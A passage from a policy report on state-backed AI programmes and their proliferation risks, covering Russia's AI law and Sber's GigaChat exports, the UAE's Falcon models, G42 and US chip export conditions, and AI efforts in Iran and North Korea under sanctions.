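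The law creates two privileged categories of model. A "sovereign" model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life, and the developer must be able to reproduce it in full. A "national" model can include foreign components with open licences, as long as the Russian developer controls them. Both must process and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia, and pass a check that they comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Gateway House describes a third category of "trusted" models, but the Atlantic Council's account of the signed law lists only these two.

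The main reward is a protected market. Seamless Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) explains that the government will list sectors that may use only sovereign or national models. Organisations in those sectors that are using another model on 1 March 2027 can keep it until September 2032 if the data stays in Russia. Kiselev calls GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. The law will probably make that niche larger and more secure.

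Developers' duties also begin on 1 March 2027, so Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, was using "sovereign" in a political sense when he said in November 2026 that Russia had two sovereign models. He presumably meant Sber's and Yandex's. GigaChat 4 may be hard to classify. It could qualify as sovereign if the government treats DeepSeek's attention method as a published idea, but "national" would fit better if the government treats the method as a foreign component.

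The values test may also affect foreign users. The Atlantic Council cites a 2025 study in which GigaChat and YandexGPT showed high levels of "hard censorship", meaning they refused to answer at all. In April 2026 a deputy digital minister, Alexander Shoitov, said that AI should have mechanisms to block certain questions and answers. A downloaded model would not include a filter built around the chatbot, but it would keep any refusals learned in training. Sber has released the base model, so a skilled user could start from that earlier stage and train it to respond differently.

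### The export offer

The law lists overseas promotion among its aims (Article 2), allows developers with state support to export and do joint research (Article 7), and makes promotion part of Russia's international AI policy (Article 12). Sber had started seeking customers abroad earlier. In June 2026 Vedyakhin told Reuters that Sber was targeting countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that want a national AI system but cannot afford to develop one. He said the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but would be cheaper and easier to adapt.

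Giving models away is part of Sberbank's strategy. Vedomosti reported in an October 2026 headline that Sberbank had called open AI models a tool of influence on the world market (*Сбербанк назвал открытые ИИ-модели инструментом влияния на мировой рынок*). This is more direct evidence of motive than exists for DeepSeek or Alibaba, because a state-owned company described its own strategy.

Much of the diplomacy goes through BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In December 2024 Putin launched the AI Alliance Network, which Gateway House says has members from 28 countries, including India. The members are national AI associations, so joining does not commit a government to buy anything. Russia has also promoted AI Success Hub, a collection of AI use cases, through the BRICS+ business forum at AI Journey. In July 2026 Russian companies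 took what Vedyakhin called an integrated AI "stack" to a conference in Shanghai, according to the Russian AI Alliance's *More Than Just a Prototype* (2026).

India comes closest to being a named customer. Gateway House refers to an announcement by Sberbank's Indian branch that India plans to use GigaChat in several sectors, but this is weak evidence of a sale because it is the seller's account of a plan. Smirnov (2026), in *Интернационал в сфере ИИ*, reports a completed transaction in which a GigaChat agent and an agent from India's CoRover.ai agreed a price, drew up the documents and signed a contract for goods, which were delivered and paid for. The fertiliser company PhosAgro took part on the Russian side. CoRover's agent ran on the company's own model, BharatGPT, so the deal shows that the two systems can trade with each other, but not that India has adopted GigaChat.

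Language is another obstacle to sales. The training data included Arabic, French and other languages, but GigaChat 4 officially supports only Russian and English. A ministry in Senegal or Peru would probably have to pay to train the model further, or start with a Chinese model instead.

### What a buyer would control

The Atlantic Council asks whether a foreign government would get a copy of the model or only access to a service in Russia, and who would manage the updates, filters and customer data. The law leaves these terms to the contract. The question is already partly settled for the flagship, because its MIT licence lets any government take a copy, run it on its own servers and change it without asking Sber.

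Sber can sell services around the weights, such as installation, extra training, security updates and hosting. A government that installs its own copy and trains its own staff would depend little on Sber. If it left Sber's engineers in charge of updates, they could change the filters or stop the service. With hosted access, the buyer's questions would go to data centres under Russian jurisdiction, where the state has extensive powers to obtain data. Kiselev argues that no global corporation would accept this, though a friendly government might.

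Hosting in Russia also carries a physical risk. In October 2026 drones damaged a Yandex data centre in Kaluga, south-west of Moscow. A foreign tax office that relied on a Russian data centre could lose its service because of a war that didn't involve its country.

An authoritarian government that buys a GigaChat model could also train its own copy to suppress opposition material or flag people who ask sensitive questions, without Moscow's help.

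### Military users and Russia's partners

The Russian armed forces can run GigaChat 4 on a closed network, as the PLA does with DeepSeek. Sber's managers would struggle to refuse a military request for help, because the Russian state controls the bank. But neither point shows that the armed forces use GigaChat. Evidence of that would have to come from a tender or a military paper that names the model.

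Russia's known battlefield AI is different from GigaChat. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, carried a small Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and used AI to find and select targets. That computer has far too little memory to run GigaChat 4, and the drone's task needs a compact vision model. A large language model would be more useful for translating intercepted messages, searching documents or writing software.

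Russia's security services have suppliers other than Sber. According to Gateway House, the state defence corporation Rostec owns 12.5% of NTechLab, whose facial recognition systems cover most Russian regions. A foreign police force might well find such a system more useful than a chatbot, and a sale of finished surveillance equipment would leave clearer records than a model download.

Belarus and Iran, two of Russia's closest partners, can obtain the flagship's weights without an agreement with Sber. They would have more trouble finding the sixteen H100s, or equivalent chips, needed to run the model. It would also add little to what they can already download from China, except perhaps in Belarus, where most people speak Russian. Both countries would gain more from a supply of chips or direct help from Russian engineers than from the weights, and so would North Korea, if any Russian technology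 reaches it.

### Why blocking sanctions do not stop a download

In April 2022 the United States imposed blocking sanctions on Sberbank. These freeze any of the bank's property in American hands and forbid Americans to do business with it. Banks and companies in other countries often avoid it too, for fear of losing access to the American financial system.

All of this works only if there is a transaction to block. Someone in Jakarta who downloads GigaChat 4 doesn't have to pay Sber, sign a contract or use a bank. The MIT licence requires only that copies keep the copyright and licence notice, so anyone who has the files can pass them on. Washington could press Hugging Face, the American website that hosts the weights, to remove them, but that would not affect the copies people already had.

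The legal position is less certain for Americans. Faisal advises them to check the sanctions rules before downloading or using the weights. The law behind most US sanctions exempts publications and other "informational materials", but it is unclear whether model weights would qualify.

Sanctions have more effect on the services Sber wants to sell than on access to the model itself. A foreign ministry can get the model for free, but if it wants Sber's engineers to install the model, train it on local languages and maintain it, the ministry has to find a bank willing to send the payment.

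## The United Arab Emirates, Falcon and G42

The United Arab Emirates can legally buy the best American chips, unlike Sberbank, which has to find American chips through intermediaries. In return, the country has had to make a series of concessions to Washington, because US officials thought its main AI company, G42, was too close to China.

The Emirati programme has two arms. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, trains the Falcon models and publishes their weights. G42, a company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, buys chips and builds data centres.

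### The Falcon models

TII released Falcon 40B in May 2023 and Falcon 180B that September. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Falcon LLM Team, 2023) describes dense models with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text. The largest was trained on more than 3.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek used slightly less compute to train V3, which it released more than a year later.

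TII rented up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s in Amazon's cloud for this work and wrote its own software to cope with slow connections between the machines. Running at 40% of peak speed, 4,096 of these chips would have needed nearly three months to train Falcon 180B. The model is therefore good evidence that the UAE could pay for and manage a large training run, but not that it had enough computing hardware at home for one.

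Falcon 180B's developers ranked it among the three best language models in the world, alongside OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large, based on their own comparison. Falcon 180B improved on Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model of the same year, but took about 4.5 times as much computing to train as the largest version of Llama 2.

TII first asked large commercial users of Falcon 40B to pay a royalty, but within about a week it dropped the demand and switched to the Apache 2.0 licence. TII's own licence for Falcon 180B allows most uses, but a company needs TII's permission to offer the model to others as a hosted service. The Falcon team calls its licensing "permissive", which is fair for a ministry running a private copy but less so for a cloud provider.

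The team said it released its models openly to encourage open science and speed up the growth of an open ecosystem. It also published 600 billion tokens of its web data, which other developers could use to train their own models. Unlike Sberbank, TII has not described its models as a tool of influence. Prestige and recruitment were probably motives too, since the UAE is a small country that has to attract most of its AI researchers from abroad.

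TII later concentrated on smaller models. The Falcon-H1 family of May 2025 ranges from 0.5 to 34 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning version followed in January 2026. According to *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), each Falcon-H1 layer has two parallel branches, one using attention and the other Mamba-2, which keeps a running summary of the text. GigaChat 4 combines similar methods, but in separate layers.

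At two bytes per parameter, the 3-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 takes up about 6 gigabytes, so it can run on a good laptop. Controls on data-centre chips therefore have almost no effect on who can use it. But the model would give a foreign army little that it couldn't get from a small version of Qwen.

### G42 and its owners

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser and the president's brother. Its shareholders include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and two American firms, Microsoft and the private equity company Silver Lake. The American investors make G42 harder to classify than TII. But a serving security official chairs its board and the state has invested in it, so it fits the definition of a state programme much better than DeepSeek does.

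G42 used to buy equipment from Huawei and had other Chinese partners. In January 2024, after a critical newspaper report and a letter from a congressional committee, G42's *Statement on the New York Times article* "categorically" denied the alleged connections to the Chinese government and its military industry. The company said working with some Chinese firms was standard practice in the technology business.

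### The alleged transfer to Huawei

A more serious allegation came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US spy agencies had obtained intelligence in 2022 that G42 had provided technology to Huawei. The agencies believed China then used the technology to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The report, Sevastopulo's *China used Emirati tech to upgrade missiles, Biden spies claimed* (2025), relied on six people familiar with the intelligence for the link between G42 and the missiles.

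The details had fewer sources. Two people said the technology went to Huawei. One of them and another person identified the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17. Two people said the technology involved software to optimise the missiles' flight.

It is still unknown exactly what G42 allegedly handed over. It may not have been AI, since engineers also use conventional programs to calculate flight paths, and the report does not mention Falcon or any other AI model. US officials disagreed about whether G42 knew that the technology would help the Chinese military, and a few were more cautious about the intelligence itself. The newspaper found no evidence that a transfer would have broken any law.

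G42 rejected the "false and defamatory allegations" and called the idea of a leak to Huawei while Huawei was its supplier "factually baseless". Having Huawei as a supplier doesn't help G42's case much, because customers and suppliers often exchange technical information. Huawei called the claim "entirely untrue" and said that no technology from G42 had been used in this way.

Some later accounts went further than the original report. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, described the technology as improving targeting and flight, but Sevastopulo mentions only range and flight. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee wrote that G42 had provided "U.S. technology", but the Financial Times did not say where the technology came from. The origin matters because G42 could have needed an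 American licence to pass US-controlled software to Huawei, which was on the Entity List.

China already had both missiles before 2022, so G42's technology could at most have improved them. The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025) quotes a former CIA expert who said that China had spent the 2010s building and delivering missiles, including these two, that surpassed their American equivalents. A longer range would still be valuable. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* reports that US officials believe the upgrade would give Chinese fighters more time to target American ones in a war over Taiwan.

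If the account is true, the transfer was proliferation, because it gave China's armed forces a better weapon. But all the public evidence comes from unnamed people describing unpublished intelligence, and both companies deny the account.

### The removal of Huawei and Microsoft's investment

According to The Week, officials in the Biden White House responded by telling Sheikh Tahnoon that the UAE had to choose either the United States or China for its AI industry. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, reportedly warned senior Emiratis, "one strike and you're out". In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the UAE, which allowed the US government to refuse G42 the hardware it needed.

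In December 2023 G42 announced that it would cut ties with its Chinese hardware suppliers. Fortune (2023) quoted its chief executive, Peng Xiao, as saying, "We cannot work with both sides."

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The deal came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes as a binding set of standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* adds that G42 moved work onto Microsoft's cloud and gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used the technology. Microsoft is well placed to do this because it understands the systems, but it also owns part of G42.

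Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed the investment because it had pushed out Huawei. It is less clear when G42 finished removing the equipment. TNW says the company did so before Microsoft invested, while FDD says only that G42 had promised to do it. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had severed its Chinese ties.

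The first permissions to export chips to the UAE were narrow. In late 2024 the Biden administration allowed exports to a Microsoft facility there, and GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE* reported that China, its officials and anyone under sanctions would be barred from using the facility. G42 obtained some licences of its own to buy Nvidia chips.

### The Regulated Technology Environment and the 35,000 chips

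President Trump withdrew the previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule and negotiated directly with the UAE. In May 2025 the two governments agreed a partnership under which the UAE could buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. According to Middle East Eye, 400,000 would go to data centres and projects run by American companies in the UAE, and 100,000 to G42.

In October the United States approved chip exports worth billions of dollars, but only to American companies, so G42 had to wait for its share. Even these exports were subject to what Smith called "very strict conditions", according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

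G42 argued that its security was already good enough. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) describes the measures at its data centres:

- The computing equipment is physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems, so an attacker who breaks into a cooling controller can't easily reach the servers.
- G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not allow Chinese nationals to work there.
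- Sensors and software record what happens inside. A sudden rise in computing might reveal that a customer was training a very large model.

G42's wider system of technical and compliance rules is called the Regulated Technology Environment. Inc. Arabia reports that G42 built the system and had it approved under BIS guidelines, and that it governs how the company may use the American chips.

The Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, on 19 November 2025. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026), a memo for the Middle East Institute, reports that the approval lets "both companies" buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, which could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 between them. TNW reports that G42 could buy the full 35,000.

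Either way, this was a big change from Falcon, which was trained on rented chips. A GB300-class processor can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If G42 had 35,000 of them and ran them together at 40% of that speed, it could repeat Falcon 180B's training in about 30 hours and reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the withdrawn rule, in about 33 days.

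G42 might not use the chips for its own models, though. It is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster for OpenAI, as part of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 (2025) said the November approval would speed up this and other projects. The Emirati ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that the first advanced chips had arrived.

G42 also agreed to let American officials see who uses its clusters, through a system it calls a "common operating picture". The UAE Embassy says the system tracks every token and workload cryptographically and checks in real time that only authorised customers have access. Such a record would be hard to alter, but it would not reveal that an apparently legitimate customer was renting the chips for someone else unless G42 had also checked who was behind that customer.

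It is unclear how much of this monitoring works yet. Helberg said in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build the system, and the embassy describes it as a pilot. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes an official US statement that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" it, although the Regulated Technology Environment was "already operational".

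### The July 2026 change in export status

The war with Iran helped the UAE get looser American export controls. The United States eased them in July 2026, a few months after American and Israeli strikes began. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the Commerce Department cited the UAE's "key role" in the operation. TNW, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Sheikh Tahnoon had approached the White House directly after the war began.

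BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which exceptions to its licence rules exporters can use. The new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took the UAE out of two groups for countries that raise concerns about chemical, biological or missile technology and put it in Country Group A:5, alongside close American partners. Exporters can send many sensitive goods to A:5 countries without individual licences under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), provided they meet certain conditions and keep records.

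The UAE did not get all the usual benefits of the group. BIS generally applies its licence requirement for the most advanced AI chips by country group, so moving the UAE into the group would have exempted every Emirati company. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE and listed who was exempt.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | STA | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
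| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | No, but BIS will "favorably review" applications | No | None |
| Other companies | No, but they can apply for approval | No | None |

National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) says that press reports made the change sound broader than it was. The chip approvals leave BIS's other end-use and end-user controls in force, so a listed company, for example, still could not freely pass on controlled items to an organisation on the Entity List.

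G42's approval lasts 270 days from 10 July 2026. If G42 and Core42 have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep the approval. BIS could still grant it, so missing the deadline would not automatically end their access to chips. The rule doesn't define what would make either company American. A majority of American shareholders might be enough, or BIS might insist on a headquarters in the United States.

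The permission for the armed forces has received less attention but may matter more for proliferation. The Emirati military can now buy advanced AI chips without a licence, and this permission has no expiry date. BIS also lifted some special restrictions on supplying Emirati projects to build rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres. The United States chose to give these benefits to a military partner, whereas the Huawei allegation concerns a transfer it did not want.

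G42 is looking for ways to meet the ownership condition. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling shares to American investors. In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, according to TNW. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision then and declined to comment. By early December 2026, it had four months left to meet the condition. In running its data centres, G42 also had to take account of a new US rule in November on supplying remote computing to Chinese companies.

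### Whether conditional access binds the UAE

Supporters of the arrangement argue that chips gave Washington influence over G42. The company gave up Huawei, accepted an American director and agreed to outside monitoring. It will need more chips every few years, which gives it a continuing reason to keep its commitments. The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, says his country is "not hedging".

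Soliman argues that clear security standards also give other emerging markets a reason to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives, because those countries know what they must do to get it. This may be true for Saudi Arabia, which can afford similar data centres. Poorer countries are less likely to follow, since few could pay for G42's level of security or offer large investments in the United States.

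China probably could not have replaced the American chips. Chinese developers are short of chips themselves, and Huawei would have struggled to supply anything close to 500,000 a year. The United States therefore had a strong bargaining position and could perhaps have asked for more, such as a published audit of the removal of Huawei equipment.

Critics think the UAE is too risky a partner for this much computing. FDD urged the administration to consider suspending further technology transfers and revoking companies' existing licences. Middle East Eye notes that a promised sale of F-35 fighters stalled under Biden because of the UAE's ties to China. The Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff say Xiao used to run a social media app that American intelligence agencies had identified as an Emirati spying tool.

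Financial ties between the UAE and the Trump family also make it harder to trust Washington's judgement. MGX used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a Trump family venture, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the July decision and wanted the commerce secretary to testify. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had also bought 49% of World Liberty shortly before Trump returned to office. Helberg rejected the suggestion that this had helped the UAE get chips, and no investigation has found improper conduct. But conditions work only if G42 believes Washington would enforce them, and these deals give it some reason to doubt that.

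The Huawei allegation is weaker evidence against the current arrangement than FDD suggests, because the intelligence dates from before G42 accepted any of the conditions. But it does expose a gap in those conditions, since monitoring a chip cluster can reveal who uses it, but engineers could still email flight software to another company. An American majority owner would have a better chance of noticing or preventing such a transfer if it had real control over G42's staff and contracts.

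The July rule's expiry date suggests that Washington still treats G42 as a security risk to manage deal by deal, although Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* interprets the rule as proof that it no longer does. TNW overstates its case when it says American ownership would turn a licence into a property right, because BIS lists the approved American companies in the same document as G42 and could amend that list too.

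Washington's leverage may nevertheless shrink as the campus grows. Cutting off G42 would now disrupt a project for OpenAI, and even without new deliveries, the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working. The Emirati authorities could still take control of those chips, whoever owned the company, and Iran, which has threatened the Stargate site, could attack them.

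## Iran and North Korea under sanctions

Iran and North Korea cannot legally import the advanced AI chips that the United States now lets the Emirati armed forces buy without a licence. Both governments still fund AI research and announce weapons that use AI. Almost all of these announcements come from officials and state media, and few outsiders can visit either country to check them.

### Iran's national AI platform

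Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, ordered a national AI effort in 2021. The government leads it because Iran has no flourishing private AI sector, according to Recorded Future (2025). In July 2024 Iran set up a National AI Organization under the presidency. The organization's expected budget was around $5 billion, according to Iran Daily's *Iran launches National AI Organization*.

The sums reported since then are far smaller. bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap* (2025) reports that Iran allocated $115.6 million to AI research in early 2025, $100 million of it as loans. Sber probably spent less than that on GigaChat 4 alone, but Iran's money had to support AI projects across the country. None of these figures is for the national AI platform alone.

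The platform was meant to give Iranian companies and researchers shared computing, models and tools, much like AI Huanxin in China. Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science, unveiled a prototype in Tehran on 15 March 2025. His office had developed it with Sharif University of Technology, Iran's top engineering school.

Accounts disagree about when the work began. Mehr News Agency's *Iran unveils 1st homegrown AI Platform* (2025) says Afshin's office had supported the project since October 2023. But CISTC's *Iran launches national AI platform, smart pathway*, an official account, says a team of 100 finished the platform in five months. That would put the start in October 2024, so Mehr may have the wrong year or may have counted earlier preparation.

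CISTC's *Iran unveils national open-source AI platform to align with global advancements* lists the platform's parts, including language models, models that combine images with text, speech tools, and software for training and monitoring models. Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads one of the research institutes involved, said the platform relied only on local tools and open-source software. In Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025), he added that it used no API (a connection to a company's hosted service) from any foreign platform and would keep working on Iran's domestic network without the global internet.

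These statements don't specify who trained the models. A foreign open-weight model running on a server in Tehran would also work without a foreign API. Afshin also announced plans for a large, open Persian language model, according to CISTC's *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*, which suggests that the prototype did not yet have one. Iran does not seem to have published parameter counts, training data or benchmark scores like those for TeleChat and GigaChat, so outsiders can't tell how much of the platform is Iranian.

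### The promised GPU centre and the missed launch

In March 2025 Afshin said that Iran had bought and installed the latest equipment for a "GPU farm", which would start work within days, but in August Afshin was still trying to get the chips running. ANA's *VP* (2025) gave early October as the new target. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* quoted Afshin warning of a possible slight delay "due to the country's circumstances". None of these announcements gives the number or type of chips, so they are not evidence that Iran could train a large model.

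Afshin scheduled a public test version of the platform for September 2025 and the final release for March 2026. Some Iranians were sceptical from the start. The Tehran daily Farhikhtegan (2025) concluded from the reactions of scientists and technologists that the country still had a long way to go.

The full launch does not appear to have happened on time. In CISTC's *Iran to launch stable version of national AI Assistant by mid-March*, Afshin had also promised a stable version of a national AI assistant by 20 March 2026. In February, researchers could test a pilot assistant that answered questions, transcribed interviews and analysed medical images, but TV BRICS's *Iran launches national AI assistant to accelerate scientific research* (2026) reported that full deployment would have to wait for the necessary infrastructure. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran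 does not seem to have announced a finished platform since.

On 6 April an airstrike hit the computing centre at Sharif University of Technology. The university blamed the United States and Israel and said the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). The New Arab reported that the data centre supported the national AI platform (*Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system*, 2026). The university's president said staff there had spent two years training Persian-language models and provided services to hundreds of companies (Al Jazeera, *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*). The staff could restore the models fairly easily if they kept copies of the weights elsewhere, but replacing the servers under sanctions would be much harder.

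It is unclear whether the centre did military work. The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) reports that the United States, the European Union and Britain had sanctioned the university over alleged cooperation with military and nuclear bodies. Iran International says the university has close ties to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Hearst's *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks* (2026) quotes a student from the centre as saying it had no military connection. The sanctions apply to the university as a whole, and no public evidence shows that the armed forces used the AI platform.

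### How Iran's military and security services use AI

The best evidence of Iranian state use of AI involves models hosted by American companies rather than Iran's national platform. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) compiles findings from several companies. Google reported that APT42, an Iranian hacking group, used its Gemini model to write and debug malicious code and to invent personas to win targets' trust. OpenAI found that another group had used ChatGPT to research industrial control equipment. The security firm Group-IB found emojis in the debugging messages of a third group's malware, a possible sign of AI use because human programmers rarely put them there.

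Recorded Future concludes that AI made Iran's hackers faster but did not give them new kinds of attack. The security firm HarfangLab thought the attackers behind one campaign against Iranian activists had built it quickly with AI and did not properly understand the result. Iran's hackers already had most of these capabilities, so this is a weak case of proliferation.

Iran's security services have also received a finished AI product from Russia. Forbidden Stories, a group of investigative journalists, used leaked company records to trace FindFace, facial recognition software made by Russia's NTechLab. An Iranian start-up obtained a licence in 2019. A company headed by an IRGC member later took over and distributed licences to firms that supplied the IRGC, the defence ministry and the intelligence ministry. The records do not prove that the authorities used FindFace against the protests of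 January 2026, though one Iranian security researcher believes they did.

Evidence of AI in Iran's weapons is much weaker. Before the war, Iranian commanders described several missiles as using AI, and bne IntelliNews reported an Iranian claim that the IRGC navy had created more than 2,600 pieces of AI-enhanced equipment. In December 2025 state media said that AI had helped air defence crews identify targets faster during a naval exercise. But Recorded Future found no independent confirmation that Iran used AI on the battlefield in 2026. From the start of the war to 1 June, no public examination of a downed Iranian drone identified an AI component.

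In its wartime statements, Iran praised hypersonic missiles and mass attacks but did not mention AI in the missiles. It had advertised the technology before the war and would have had good reason to publicise a success, so AI probably made little difference. Iran may still have used it without saying so, since fire and impact can destroy the parts that would show this.

The claims resumed soon afterwards. In August, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV described AI in missile guidance, drone swarms and air defence in *From AI-powered missiles to drone swarms* (2026). In October, The National reported in *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026) that the push to put AI into defence systems had accelerated after Iran's confrontation with Israel in 2024.

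Russia may have given Iran better drone technology than Iran had made itself. In June 2025 Ukrainian specialists examined an upgraded Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia had used against Ukraine. It carried a thermal camera and the same type of small Nvidia computer as Russia's V2U drone, and could identify targets and steer towards them without GPS. During the 2026 war, the Wall Street Journal reported that Russia had supplied Iran with parts to improve drones' navigation and targeting. Unconfirmed photographs of wreckage near Dubai also showed markings from a Russian factory. Recorded Future therefore considers a transfer of AI-capable drones plausible, but investigators have not publicly identified one among the drones that Iran fired.

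### Iran's deliveries to Hezbollah, the Houthis and other groups

Iran has armed Hezbollah in Lebanon, the Houthis in Yemen and several Iraqi militias for years. UN investigators repeatedly found Houthi missiles and drones with features of Iranian manufacture. In July 2025 Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis seized about 750 tonnes of weapons. US Central Command said the cargo included missiles, warheads, seekers (the parts that guide a missile to its target) and drone engines, along with manuals in Persian.

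American investigators have traced some parts in detail. In January 2024, a drone killed three US soldiers in Jordan in an attack that Washington blamed on an Iraqi militia. The FBI examined the wreckage and identified a navigation system from an Iranian company. US prosecutors later charged the company's founder and an employee of an American chip maker with illegally exporting technology to Iran. The case shows that investigators can learn a lot from wreckage, but prosecutors did not allege in the charges that the navigation system used AI.

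**There is no public evidence that Iran has given any of these groups an AI model, training data or separate AI software.** The many documented arms deliveries are not evidence of such transfers, because most drones and missiles can fly a set route or follow an operator's commands without AI.

The closest candidate for a transfer of Iranian military AI is the Almas anti-tank missile. Hezbollah used it against Israel in 2024, and in a naval exercise in January 2025 Iran showed a version that state media described as artificially intelligent. The shared name does not establish that Hezbollah's missiles contained a trained model, because missiles have long been able to follow an image of a target with conventional software.

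Iran could also transfer AI inside a weapon. If a missile's seeker contained a trained model, whoever fired the missile would benefit from it. To prove the model was there, an investigator would have to recover the processor and read its memory. Iranian advisers could also teach a militia to adapt an open-weight model, which would leave even less evidence. The militia could equally download the model and learn from public guides without Iran's help.

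### North Korea's laboratories and published research

North Korea has supported AI research since before it joined the socialist countries' 1985 computing plan. Programmers at the state's Korea Computer Center later wrote Silver Star, which won several international tournaments for programs that play the board game Go. The government established an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and Kim Il Sung University also has an AI institute.

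Hyuk Kim, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, surveyed North Korea's AI work for the website 38 North in January 2024, using scientific journals and state media. The projects included software to check whether people wore masks properly during the pandemic, methods for nuclear reactor safety, and a wargame that used machine learning. Some could have military value. A reactor safety method, for example, could help a power station or the reactor at Yongbyon that makes plutonium for weapons.

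The papers show what researchers can do in a laboratory but don't establish what the army has in service. Many of these projects need very little computing power. Researchers can train a mask detector on a single graphics card, for example. Nothing published so far suggests that North Korea has trained a large language model on the scale of GigaChat 4.

North Korean scientists also work with colleagues abroad, especially in China. In 2018 Joshua Pollack and Scott LaFoy, also of the James Martin Center, identified more than 1,300 papers with both North Korean and foreign authors. They judged that about 100 could be significant for weapons or other military technology. The study covered all of science, so the number involving AI would be smaller. Hyuk Kim found that some North Korean AI researchers also had foreign collaborators, including scholars in China.

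North Korea can use some foreign AI services as well. In February 2025 its external broadcaster appeared to show researchers at Kim Il Sung University working with ChatGPT. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in North Korea and has banned accounts that it linked to North Korean attempts to get remote jobs under false identities.

Theft is another possible route. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* describes a wave of cyberattacks on software used by the AI industry, in which hackers stole private information and planted backdoors on developers' computers. Google attributed one of the largest attacks to hackers linked to North Korea. The attack shows that these hackers can reach AI developers' tools, but not that they have stolen a leading model's weights.

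### The UN's limits on scientific cooperation

The UN Security Council restricted North Korea's joint research in Resolution 2321 of November 2016. The resolution requires every country to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people or groups that North Korea officially sponsors or that represent it. It exempts medical exchanges and treats other fields in two ways:

- For nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, a Security Council committee must approve each project and find that it would not help the nuclear or missile programmes.
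- For everything else, the foreign partner's own government can make that judgement, as long as it notifies the committee in advance.

The resolution does not name AI, so most AI research presumably falls under the looser procedure. China could lawfully approve a joint project on machine translation if it told the committee first, but a project to design aircraft with machine learning would need the committee's approval.

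Two other resolutions affect AI. Resolution 2270, from March 2016, requires countries to prevent specialised teaching of North Koreans in subjects that could help the weapons programmes, including advanced computer simulation and related computer science. Resolution 2397, from December 2017, bans sales to North Korea of almost all machinery and electrical equipment, including computers and chips.

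From 2009 a UN Panel of Experts investigated violations of the sanctions on North Korea, including joint academic work. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, and it closed at the end of April. The restrictions remain binding, but the UN no longer has independent investigators to report on them.

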